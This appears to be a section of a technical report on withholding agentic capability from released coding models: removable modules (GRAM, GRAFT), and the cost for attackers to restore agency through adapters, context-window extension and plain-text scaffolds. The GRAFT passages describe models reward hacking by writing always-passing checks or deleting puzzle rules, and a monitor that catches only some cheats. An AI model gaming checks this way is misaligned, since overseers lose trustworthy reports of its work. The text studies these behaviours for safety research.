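The auxiliary spread determines how much of a domain leaks into the core. Roland and colleagues measure this with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict the same text equally well. In an experiment on children's stories, with story topics as the domains, raising the spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on ordinary stories from 0.90 to 0.97. It also raised the ratio on topics whose modules they had deleted from 0.69 to 0.89, and fine-tuning then raised it to 0.97. At full spread, then, a little training could restore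 almost everything that deleting a module removed. The experiments on real text used a spread of 0.5, so about half of the virology batches still trained the part that a developer would publish.

### GRAM compared with filtering

Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and about 40 million tokens from each of four removable domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language. Each module had 49 million parameters. With all the modules off, or with any one of them on, the model performed much like a separate model trained on filtered data. GRAM needed only one training run for this, while filtering needed five.

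The story experiment shows how close the two methods came. MaxEnt in the table is an unlearning method.

| Method | Ordinary stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed relatively more at larger sizes, though there was only one run per method at 2 and 5 billion. The deficit on the removed domains was still mild in some models. In a single run at 200 million parameters, the model had a compute ratio of 0.69 on those domains after its modules were deleted, meaning it predicted that text as well as an ordinary model 69% of the way through training. Roland and colleagues suspect that most of what a small model learns about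 any domain is general language, which the core picks up from other text.

In a small relearning test, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a removed domain, about 0.5 million tokens, and repeated the passages up to 200 times. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, while most of MaxEnt's effect disappeared. They describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect that one with substantially more data or compute would achieve partial recovery, even from filtered models.

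The test also became easier to pass as the models grew, because it used the same amount of text at every size. Half a million tokens was about 22% of a domain's training text for the smallest model, 1.3% at 800 million parameters and 0.2% at 5 billion. Agent builders have far more data. Even the 78 trajectories Xiao and colleagues used to improve GLM-4.5 contained 3.3 million tokens, six times as much.

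A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in most of the tests. Roland and colleagues trained a core without the removable domains, froze it, and trained a LoRA adapter for each domain. A developer could build a private agent the same way and publish only the core. GRAM performed better when several modules were on at once, and much better when half the training text had no label. In that last test, on 400-million-parameter models, the compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering or adapters. Trajectories are fairly easy to label, so GRAM's advantage with unlabeled text would matter mainly for agentic skill that the model picks up from other text.

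Modules can also be much narrower. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that gives every source of training data its own set of neurons, so a developer can delete what the model learned from a single source. This is better suited to removing particular facts than to removing a skill the model learned from thousands of sources.

### Routing behaviour learned through RL

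GRAM separates domains during pretraining, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive post-training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing during post-training. Its method, GRAFT, targets reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. GRAFT is the closest existing work to a removable agency module.

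GRAFT freezes a pretrained model and adds two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. During RL, a monitor flags attempts it recognises as cheating. Flagged attempts update only the removable adapter, at double strength, and all other attempts update both. The model also trains on separate tasks with only the permanent adapter switched on, so this adapter learns to work alone.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return a solution and code to check it, and it earned the reward if the check passed. It could cheat by writing a check that always passes, deleting a rule, or solving an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the always-passing check. Penalising flagged attempts stopped that cheat, but the model then learned to delete the rule in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters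 were on. Once they deleted the removable adapter, the model almost never cheated, and its rate of honest solutions was about 16 percentage points higher than before RL.

They also trained Qwen3-32B by SFT on recorded runs of coding agents. Half of the runs contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labeled. On 99 new tasks of up to 64 turns, with a prompt that told the model to cheat, the GRAFT model never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered runs both cheated about 30% of the time. GRAFT solved about as many tasks honestly as perfect filtering did. Each method had only one training run. The test also used a prompt rather than further training to bring the cheating back, so it gives little evidence of how quickly an attacker could retrain the model to cheat.

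The Qwen3-32B experiment kept the agentic skill and removed the cheating. For a tool-only release, a developer would instead send the agentic skill to the removable adapter and train the permanent one on single coding questions. GRAFT works by sorting good attempts from bad ones within the same task, but in agentic RL every attempt is agentic, so the monitor would flag them all. The permanent adapter would then learn only from the separate coding questions, which would amount to training an agent and a tool separately.

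Flagging only part of each attempt, such as the recovery from a failed command, could also remove skill that the intended task needs. Ward and colleagues warn that the removable adapter can absorb such skill, which is then lost when the developer deletes the adapter. In their toy experiments, GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty for cheating.

### Whether agentic skill would stay in its module

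Each of GRAM's four domains made up only a quarter of a percent of the training text and had its own vocabulary or syntax. When Roland and colleagues deleted a module, most of the additional error fell on a small number of domain-specific tokens. A coding trajectory has few such tokens beyond the format of its tool calls. The core is also active while a module trains, so the module mainly learns what the core cannot already do. Deleting an agency module might therefore leave most of the model's agentic ability intact.

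*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RL on tool calls, splitting the activations of both versions into features that were either shared or specific to one version. Amplifying a single feature specific to the RL version raised its rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts, which is some evidence that tool use may be compact enough to remove.

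But some of the skill lay in the shared features. When Shportko and colleagues passed the original model's activations through the same set of features, the model named a correct tool in 6.8% of cases, up from zero, without any fine-tuning, though it never produced the required tool-call format. They infer that the format depends on narrow features that RL added, while the choice of tool depends partly on features that both versions share. Removing the format is the least useful, because a scaffold like mini-swe-agent can take commands from plain text. The experiment tested only single tool calls, so it does not show where the skills for long tasks are located.

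An experiment with search agents gives similar evidence. In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) froze a Qwen model and used RL to train one adapter for reasoning and another for the text inside tool calls. The gradients from the two kinds of text were nearly at right angles, which suggests that training can separate them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, the 7-billion-parameter model answered about 43% correctly with both adapters. Its accuracy fell to 41.2% without the tool adapter and to 33.2% without the reasoning adapter.

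The frozen model could evidently already write usable search queries, and RL had mainly improved the reasoning around them. This reasoning included the decision to search, because the tool adapter took over only once a search had begun. A developer who withheld the tool adapter would therefore still release nearly all of the agent's ability. Withholding the reasoning adapter instead would make the released model less useful. The agents in this experiment made at most four searches per question, so longer tasks might depend more on skills that neither adapter isolates.

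Absorption might remove more than this suggests. An agency module trained on labelled trajectories could also absorb what the model learns about recovering from errors when it trains on forum posts and tutorials, which a trajectory filter would leave in the training data. The core would then be a worse starting point for an attacker than a model trained without trajectories, but the coding tool would also lose some of its debugging skill. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and Roland and colleagues think clean separation may be impossible when the overlap is large.

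### Retraining a withheld adapter

Anyone with the published core can train a replacement for the missing module. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared ways of teaching tool calls to six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On tests that resembled the training data, SFT with a LoRA adapter gave the best result in 15 of 18 settings, and it also beat SFT that trained all the weights. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that, under RL, even the smallest LoRA adapters perform about as well as training every weight.

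Training a model into an agent can require only modest hardware. *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management* (2025) describes agent adapters of about 119 million parameters, and a full fine-tuning run for its 3-billion-parameter model took about 4.5 hours on one workstation GPU, or $9 at SERA's price per GPU-hour. The starting model had already been trained to call tools, so starting from a core without that training would cost more.

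The attacker's adapter would not have to match the design of the missing module. At 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues got similar results whether they built GRAM's modules from extra neurons or from LoRA adapters. GRAM might make the attacker's work slightly easier, because it trains the core to operate with a module attached, but nobody has tested this.

An attacker could not easily copy the developer's private data, such as trajectories from its best unreleased agent or the tasks it built for RL, so the private agent might stay ahead of anything outsiders could make from the core. But outsiders would still start from a strong coding model, and leaving trajectories out of midtraining lowered Lightning's score on SWE-bench Verified by only three points after the same SFT.

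A developer could test an agency module by repeating the Lightning experiment with trajectories routed into a GRAM module during midtraining. The developer would then delete the module and give the core the same SFT. If the core scored only as high as the copy midtrained without trajectories, the module would have let the developer keep a private agent but protected the public release no more than leaving the trajectories out.

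## Short context windows and missing tool interfaces

Leaving out two late additions to training that agents use takes much less effort than building in a removable module, which developers have to plan for before pretraining. One is the long-context stage, which lengthens the model's context window, the most text it can work with at once, including its own replies. The other is training in a tool-calling format. A model released without them would have a context window of about 8,000 tokens and reply in ordinary prose. Attackers can restore both cheaply, and an agent with a good scaffold can often work without them.

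### How a coding task fills the window

An agent's window fills up because the scaffold adds every command and its result to the text the model reads at the next step. Suppose the instructions and bug report take 2,000 tokens, and each step adds 250 tokens of reasoning and commands and 750 tokens of output. A bug fix with 40 steps then needs

$$2{,}000 + 40 \times (250 + 750) = 42{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

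This is close to the average of 42,400 tokens in the trajectories that Xiao and colleagues used to improve GLM-4.5. Some tasks need far more. When Singhal and colleagues tested a Lightning model without midtraining on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, 4.1% of its attempts failed because they filled the 256,000-token context window.

A short context window would make a model less useful for ordinary work as well as for acting as an agent. At 1,000 tokens per step, an 8,000-token window is full after eight steps. At ten tokens per line, the same window holds only about 800 lines of code, so a programmer could not ask the model how several large files fit together.

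### Why rotary encodings limit length

The window is limited mainly by how the model represents word order. In each attention head, the model compares a list of numbers for the current token, the query, with a similar list for each earlier token, the key. Many open models mark positions with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each list of $d$ numbers into pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. At position $m$, it rotates pair $j$ by the angle $m\theta_j$, where $\theta_j = 10{,}000^{-2j/d}$. If we write the points as complex numbers, a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ contribute

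$$\mathrm{Re}\big[(q\,e^{im\theta_j})(k\,e^{in\theta_j})^*\big] = \mathrm{Re}\big[q\,k^*\,e^{i(m-n)\theta_j}\big]$$

to the attention score. The star reverses the key's rotation, so only the distance $m-n$ matters.

Pairs that rotate slowly cause the trouble. With $d = 128$, the slowest pair turns by only 54 degrees over 8,192 tokens. At a distance of 32,768 tokens it would turn by 217 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) fitted a score function that stayed between about −1 and 1 at trained distances but exceeded 8,000 beyond them. The original LLaMA model, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, predicted text about as badly as an untrained model when they gave it 4,096 tokens.

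### Position interpolation from 8K to 32K

Their solution, position interpolation, squeezes the new positions into the old range. If $L$ is the original window and $L'$ the longer one, the model treats position $m$ as $mL/L'$, and the contribution to the score becomes

$$\mathrm{Re}\big[q\,k^*\,e^{i(m-n)\theta_j L/L'}\big]$$

Extending a model from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens makes $L/L'$ a quarter. Token 20,000 gets the rotation that token 5,000 had before, and the slowest pair again turns by at most 54 degrees. Token 5 moves to position 1.25, which did not occur in training but lies between two positions that did. Chen, Wong and colleagues prove that the attention score there stays close to a straight line between its values at those two positions. Their bound is about 600 times tighter than the known bound for positions outside the original range.

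The squeezing makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. The fastest pair used to turn by 57 degrees from one token to the next and now turns by 14, so the model needs some fine-tuning to adjust. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, reduced this problem by slowing only the pairs that need it:

$$\theta_j' = (1-\gamma_j)\,\frac{\theta_j}{s} + \gamma_j\,\theta_j, \qquad s = \frac{L'}{L}$$

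For LLaMA models, $\gamma_j$ is 1 if the pair makes more than 32 turns within the original window and 0 if it makes less than one. It rises gradually in between. In the 8K example, the fastest pair makes about 1,300 turns and keeps its speed, while the slowest makes 0.15 of a turn and drops to a quarter of its speed. YaRN also adjusts how sharply attention concentrates on the best matches.

*LongLoRA* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2023) reduces the compute needed to fine-tune a model for longer contexts. During training, each attention head compares tokens only within groups a quarter as long as the text. Half the heads use groups shifted by half a group, so information can pass between groups. The finished model uses ordinary attention. Training LoRA adapters alone was not enough, but the results nearly matched full fine-tuning when the embedding and normalisation layers, which hold under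 2% of the weights, were also trained.

The table lists the training done in each project. Each token count is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size and the length of the text.

| Method | Model | Window | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | LLaMA 7B | 2,048 to 2,560 | 10,000 | 5.2 billion |
| Position interpolation | LLaMA 7B | 2,048 to 32,768 | 1,000 | 4.3 billion |
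| YaRN | Llama 2 7B | 4,096 to 65,536 | 400 | 1.7 billion |
| YaRN | Llama 2 7B | 4,096 to 131,072 | 600 | 2.5 billion |
| LongLoRA | Llama 2 7B | 4,096 to 32,768 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion |

Even in 2023, the limit was cheap to remove. The LongLoRA run took 24.6 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or about $400 at SERA's price per GPU-hour. After 200 training steps, models extended by position interpolation could find a number hidden anywhere in the longer window, but they lost some ability on short texts. When LLaMA 7B was extended to 32,768 tokens, its score on a test of yes-or-no questions fell from 76.1% to 64.7%, and its scores on four other tests fell by 2 to 6 points.

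### Accepting long text and using it well

YaRN can also extend a model's context window without any training, by changing the scale factor as the text gets longer. Peng and colleagues report that this more than doubles the window. But they measured this by perplexity, which mostly depends on nearby words, so a model can score well without using anything further back.

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, found that a model using YaRN without further training did about as well as one whose input they had cropped to the original length. At twice the training length, the YaRN model retrieved a fact hidden among similar ones in only 0.5% of trials. They argue that any such rescaling of the positional embeddings has to slow the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions, which attention heads use to find distant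 text by its meaning.

Their own method, DroPE, removes the rotations after pretraining. The model can still infer the order of tokens because each token attends only to those before it. Rotations make pretraining much faster, but a model can do without them after a short period of further training at the original length, with no long documents. In the test where untrained YaRN retrieved 0.5% of the facts, DroPE retrieved 41.6%. On three long-document tasks, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 with DroPE, 19.1 with untrained YaRN and 20.0 with no extension.

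DroPE trained Llama 2 7B on a further 20 billion tokens. At the GPU speed and price assumed for TAR, that would cost about $3,700, nine times as much as the LongLoRA run. An attacker with long documents, which anyone training a coding agent has, would probably choose LongLoRA, the older method.

A developer could look for a position encoding that is harder to extend to longer contexts. Some older models learn a separate vector for each position, so they have no vectors for positions beyond the last one. Chen, Wong and colleagues expect that interpolation would work on these models too, since vision researchers had already used it to adapt image models to larger pictures.

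Results on agents suggest that a short window matters even less than these retrieval tests imply. The checkpoint that solved 10% of SWE-bench Verified before it had seen any trajectories had an 8,000-token window that Qin and colleagues had simply stretched with YaRN. Singhal and colleagues gave the same SFT, on sequences of 256,000 tokens, to two versions of Lightning's base model. The version with an 8,000-token window then scored 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and the version already extended to a million tokens scored 60.7%, a difference within the usual variation between runs. Training on long trajectories had evidently lengthened the shorter window.

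### Scaffolds that manage the context

Users can also leave the context window unchanged and use the scaffold to control what goes into it. The most common method is compaction, in which the model summarises the history whenever it grows too long and continues from the summary. This works if the early details no longer matter, but an agent whose summary omits an error message may repeat the mistake that caused it.

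Another method, described in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), is for the model to open a separate context for each subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer to the main context. Suppose the 40-step bug fix splits into eight subtasks of five steps. Each context starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and each subtask takes 5,000 tokens of work. If each request and each answer takes 100 tokens, the main context grows to only 3,600 tokens. The whole job then fits in an 8,000-token window, provided that it divides cleanly and no single output is too long.

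A scaffold can also keep the material outside the window, in a file or database that the model searches as needed. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, combined this with recursive calls. Their scaffold stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python session and tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to read parts of it. The process then runs as follows:

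1. The model writes code to inspect the text and cut it into pieces.
2. The code can call the model again on any piece, including inside a loop, and store the answers in new variables.
3. The scaffold shows the model only a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
4. The model continues until it puts a final answer in a designated variable.

If each turn adds at most 500 tokens, an 8,000-token window fits about 16 turns, and each turn can start hundreds of calls. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters. OpenCode in the table is an open-source coding agent, and the scores are out of 100.

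| Method | Questions about code (up to 4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6–11 million) | Counting labelled entries (131,000) | Comparing pairs of entries (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 50.0 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| OpenCode with the prompt in a file | 40.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| Python session, no recursive calls | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
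| Python session, recursive calls | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |

Moving the text out of the window brought most of the benefit on the first two tasks. Recursive calls helped more when the answer depended on nearly every line. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 gained even more from the scaffold on the last task. It scored 0.1 alone, 43.9 with the Python session and 58.0 with recursive calls added, although the text easily fitted into its 272,000-token window. Models don't always use a long window well, so scaffolds like this are worth having even for models that have one.

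Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the experiment with two other open models and found that one level of recursion helped on complex tasks but a second level lowered accuracy. In one case, the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also saw mixed results from deeper recursion with Qwen3-Coder, which they attributed to the model's frequent syntax errors spreading through the nested calls. The small Qwen3-8B performed poorly even with the scaffold, but fine-tuning it on 1,000 trajectories from the larger model raised its scores by a median of 28%.

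This is a problem for a tool-only coding model, because the scaffold depends on writing short, correct programs, which the developer has trained the model to do. These tests mostly involve reading long inputs, though, and none used a model limited to 8,000 tokens. An agent that has to change a large codebase might lose track of its own edits in ways a question-answering test would not reveal.

### Actions in plain text

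A missing tool-calling format is even easier to work around, because scaffolds like mini-swe-agent extract commands from plain text. The scaffold prompts the model to mark each command, for instance with a pair of tags, and stops generation at the closing tag. This approach dates back to ReAct, an early prompting method that had models alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations.

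Notation matters a lot for models without agentic training. Qin and colleagues tested four notations with two base models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Markdown is a light way to format text with headings, and XML marks the start and end of each part with tags.

| Notation | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| XML | 27.0% | 38.0% |
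| Markdown with XML tags | 33.0% | 42.0% |

If a program insists on a strict notation such as JSON, the user can enforce it with constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the software works out the set $A$ of tokens that would keep the output valid and rules out all others:

$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

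Suppose the next token has to be the name of a tool, either "search" or "run". The model gives "search" a probability of 2% and "run" 1%, and would most likely have written a sentence instead. Excluding every other token and rescaling these two probabilities gives 67% and 33%, so the model always names a real tool. It may still name the wrong one, since the method guarantees only the form of a call. Anyone running the weights can use this method, because they control how the model picks its tokens.

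Models learn most of the tool-call format from ordinary instruction data. Training on such data raised the share of valid tool calls in Qin and colleagues' model from 79.8% to 97.1% before any training on trajectories.

Training for tool use still makes a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B's base model solved 34.2% of tasks and the finished version 49.4%, while MiMo-V2.5 went from 37.7% to 74.0%. These figures overstate what a native tool format contributes, because post-training taught the models much else and the finished versions ran in a different scaffold. MiMo's base model ended 34.7% of its attempts without changing any code, compared with 1.6% for the finished model, which suggests that the gain came more from persistence than from the tool format. Fine-tuning on trajectories can supply that persistence, which a scaffold that reads plain text can't do.

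### Casual users and long reinforcement learning runs

Even a limit that an expert can remove in a day might stop people who only want to download a model and run it. Someone who puts a model with an 8,000-token context window into a simple scaffold will see it fail after a few steps and may give up. But one expert can publish a copy with a longer window. Extending the window with YaRN requires no new attention code and adds no computation when the model runs, so the extended copy is as easy to use as the original.

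A short window could also obstruct RL. If every attempt ends after six steps, any task that needs more will fail every time, and RL will stall. An attacker would have to extend the window first, or train on subtasks short enough to fit. Zhang and colleagues found that skill learned on shorter inputs can carry over to longer ones. They used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in their recursive scaffold on texts of 64,000 tokens, and the model also improved on texts of a million tokens that contained four times as many items to find. Long attempts make RL expensive, but equally so for a model released with a long window.

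The added cost is therefore roughly the cost of the extension. If LongLoRA's cost grows in proportion to model size, extending a 32-billion-parameter model to 32,768 tokens would cost about $1,800, or $360 if 200 steps are enough. This would at most nearly double SERA's $2,000 cost. An attacker with a budget for 100 billion tokens of SFT would pay nothing extra, as the Lightning comparison shows. Smaller runs might need the separate extension, since Qwen2.5-72B was turned into an agent with 400 million tokens of trajectories, only half of what position interpolation used in its first 200 steps at 32,768 tokens.

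A short context window would hurt honest users too, because they would have to extend it before the model could read a large codebase, so it is a poor tradeoff for the developer. Leaving out the tool-calling format does less harm, since a programmer who copies commands by hand never needs it, but the omission hardly slows down anyone who can write a scaffold.
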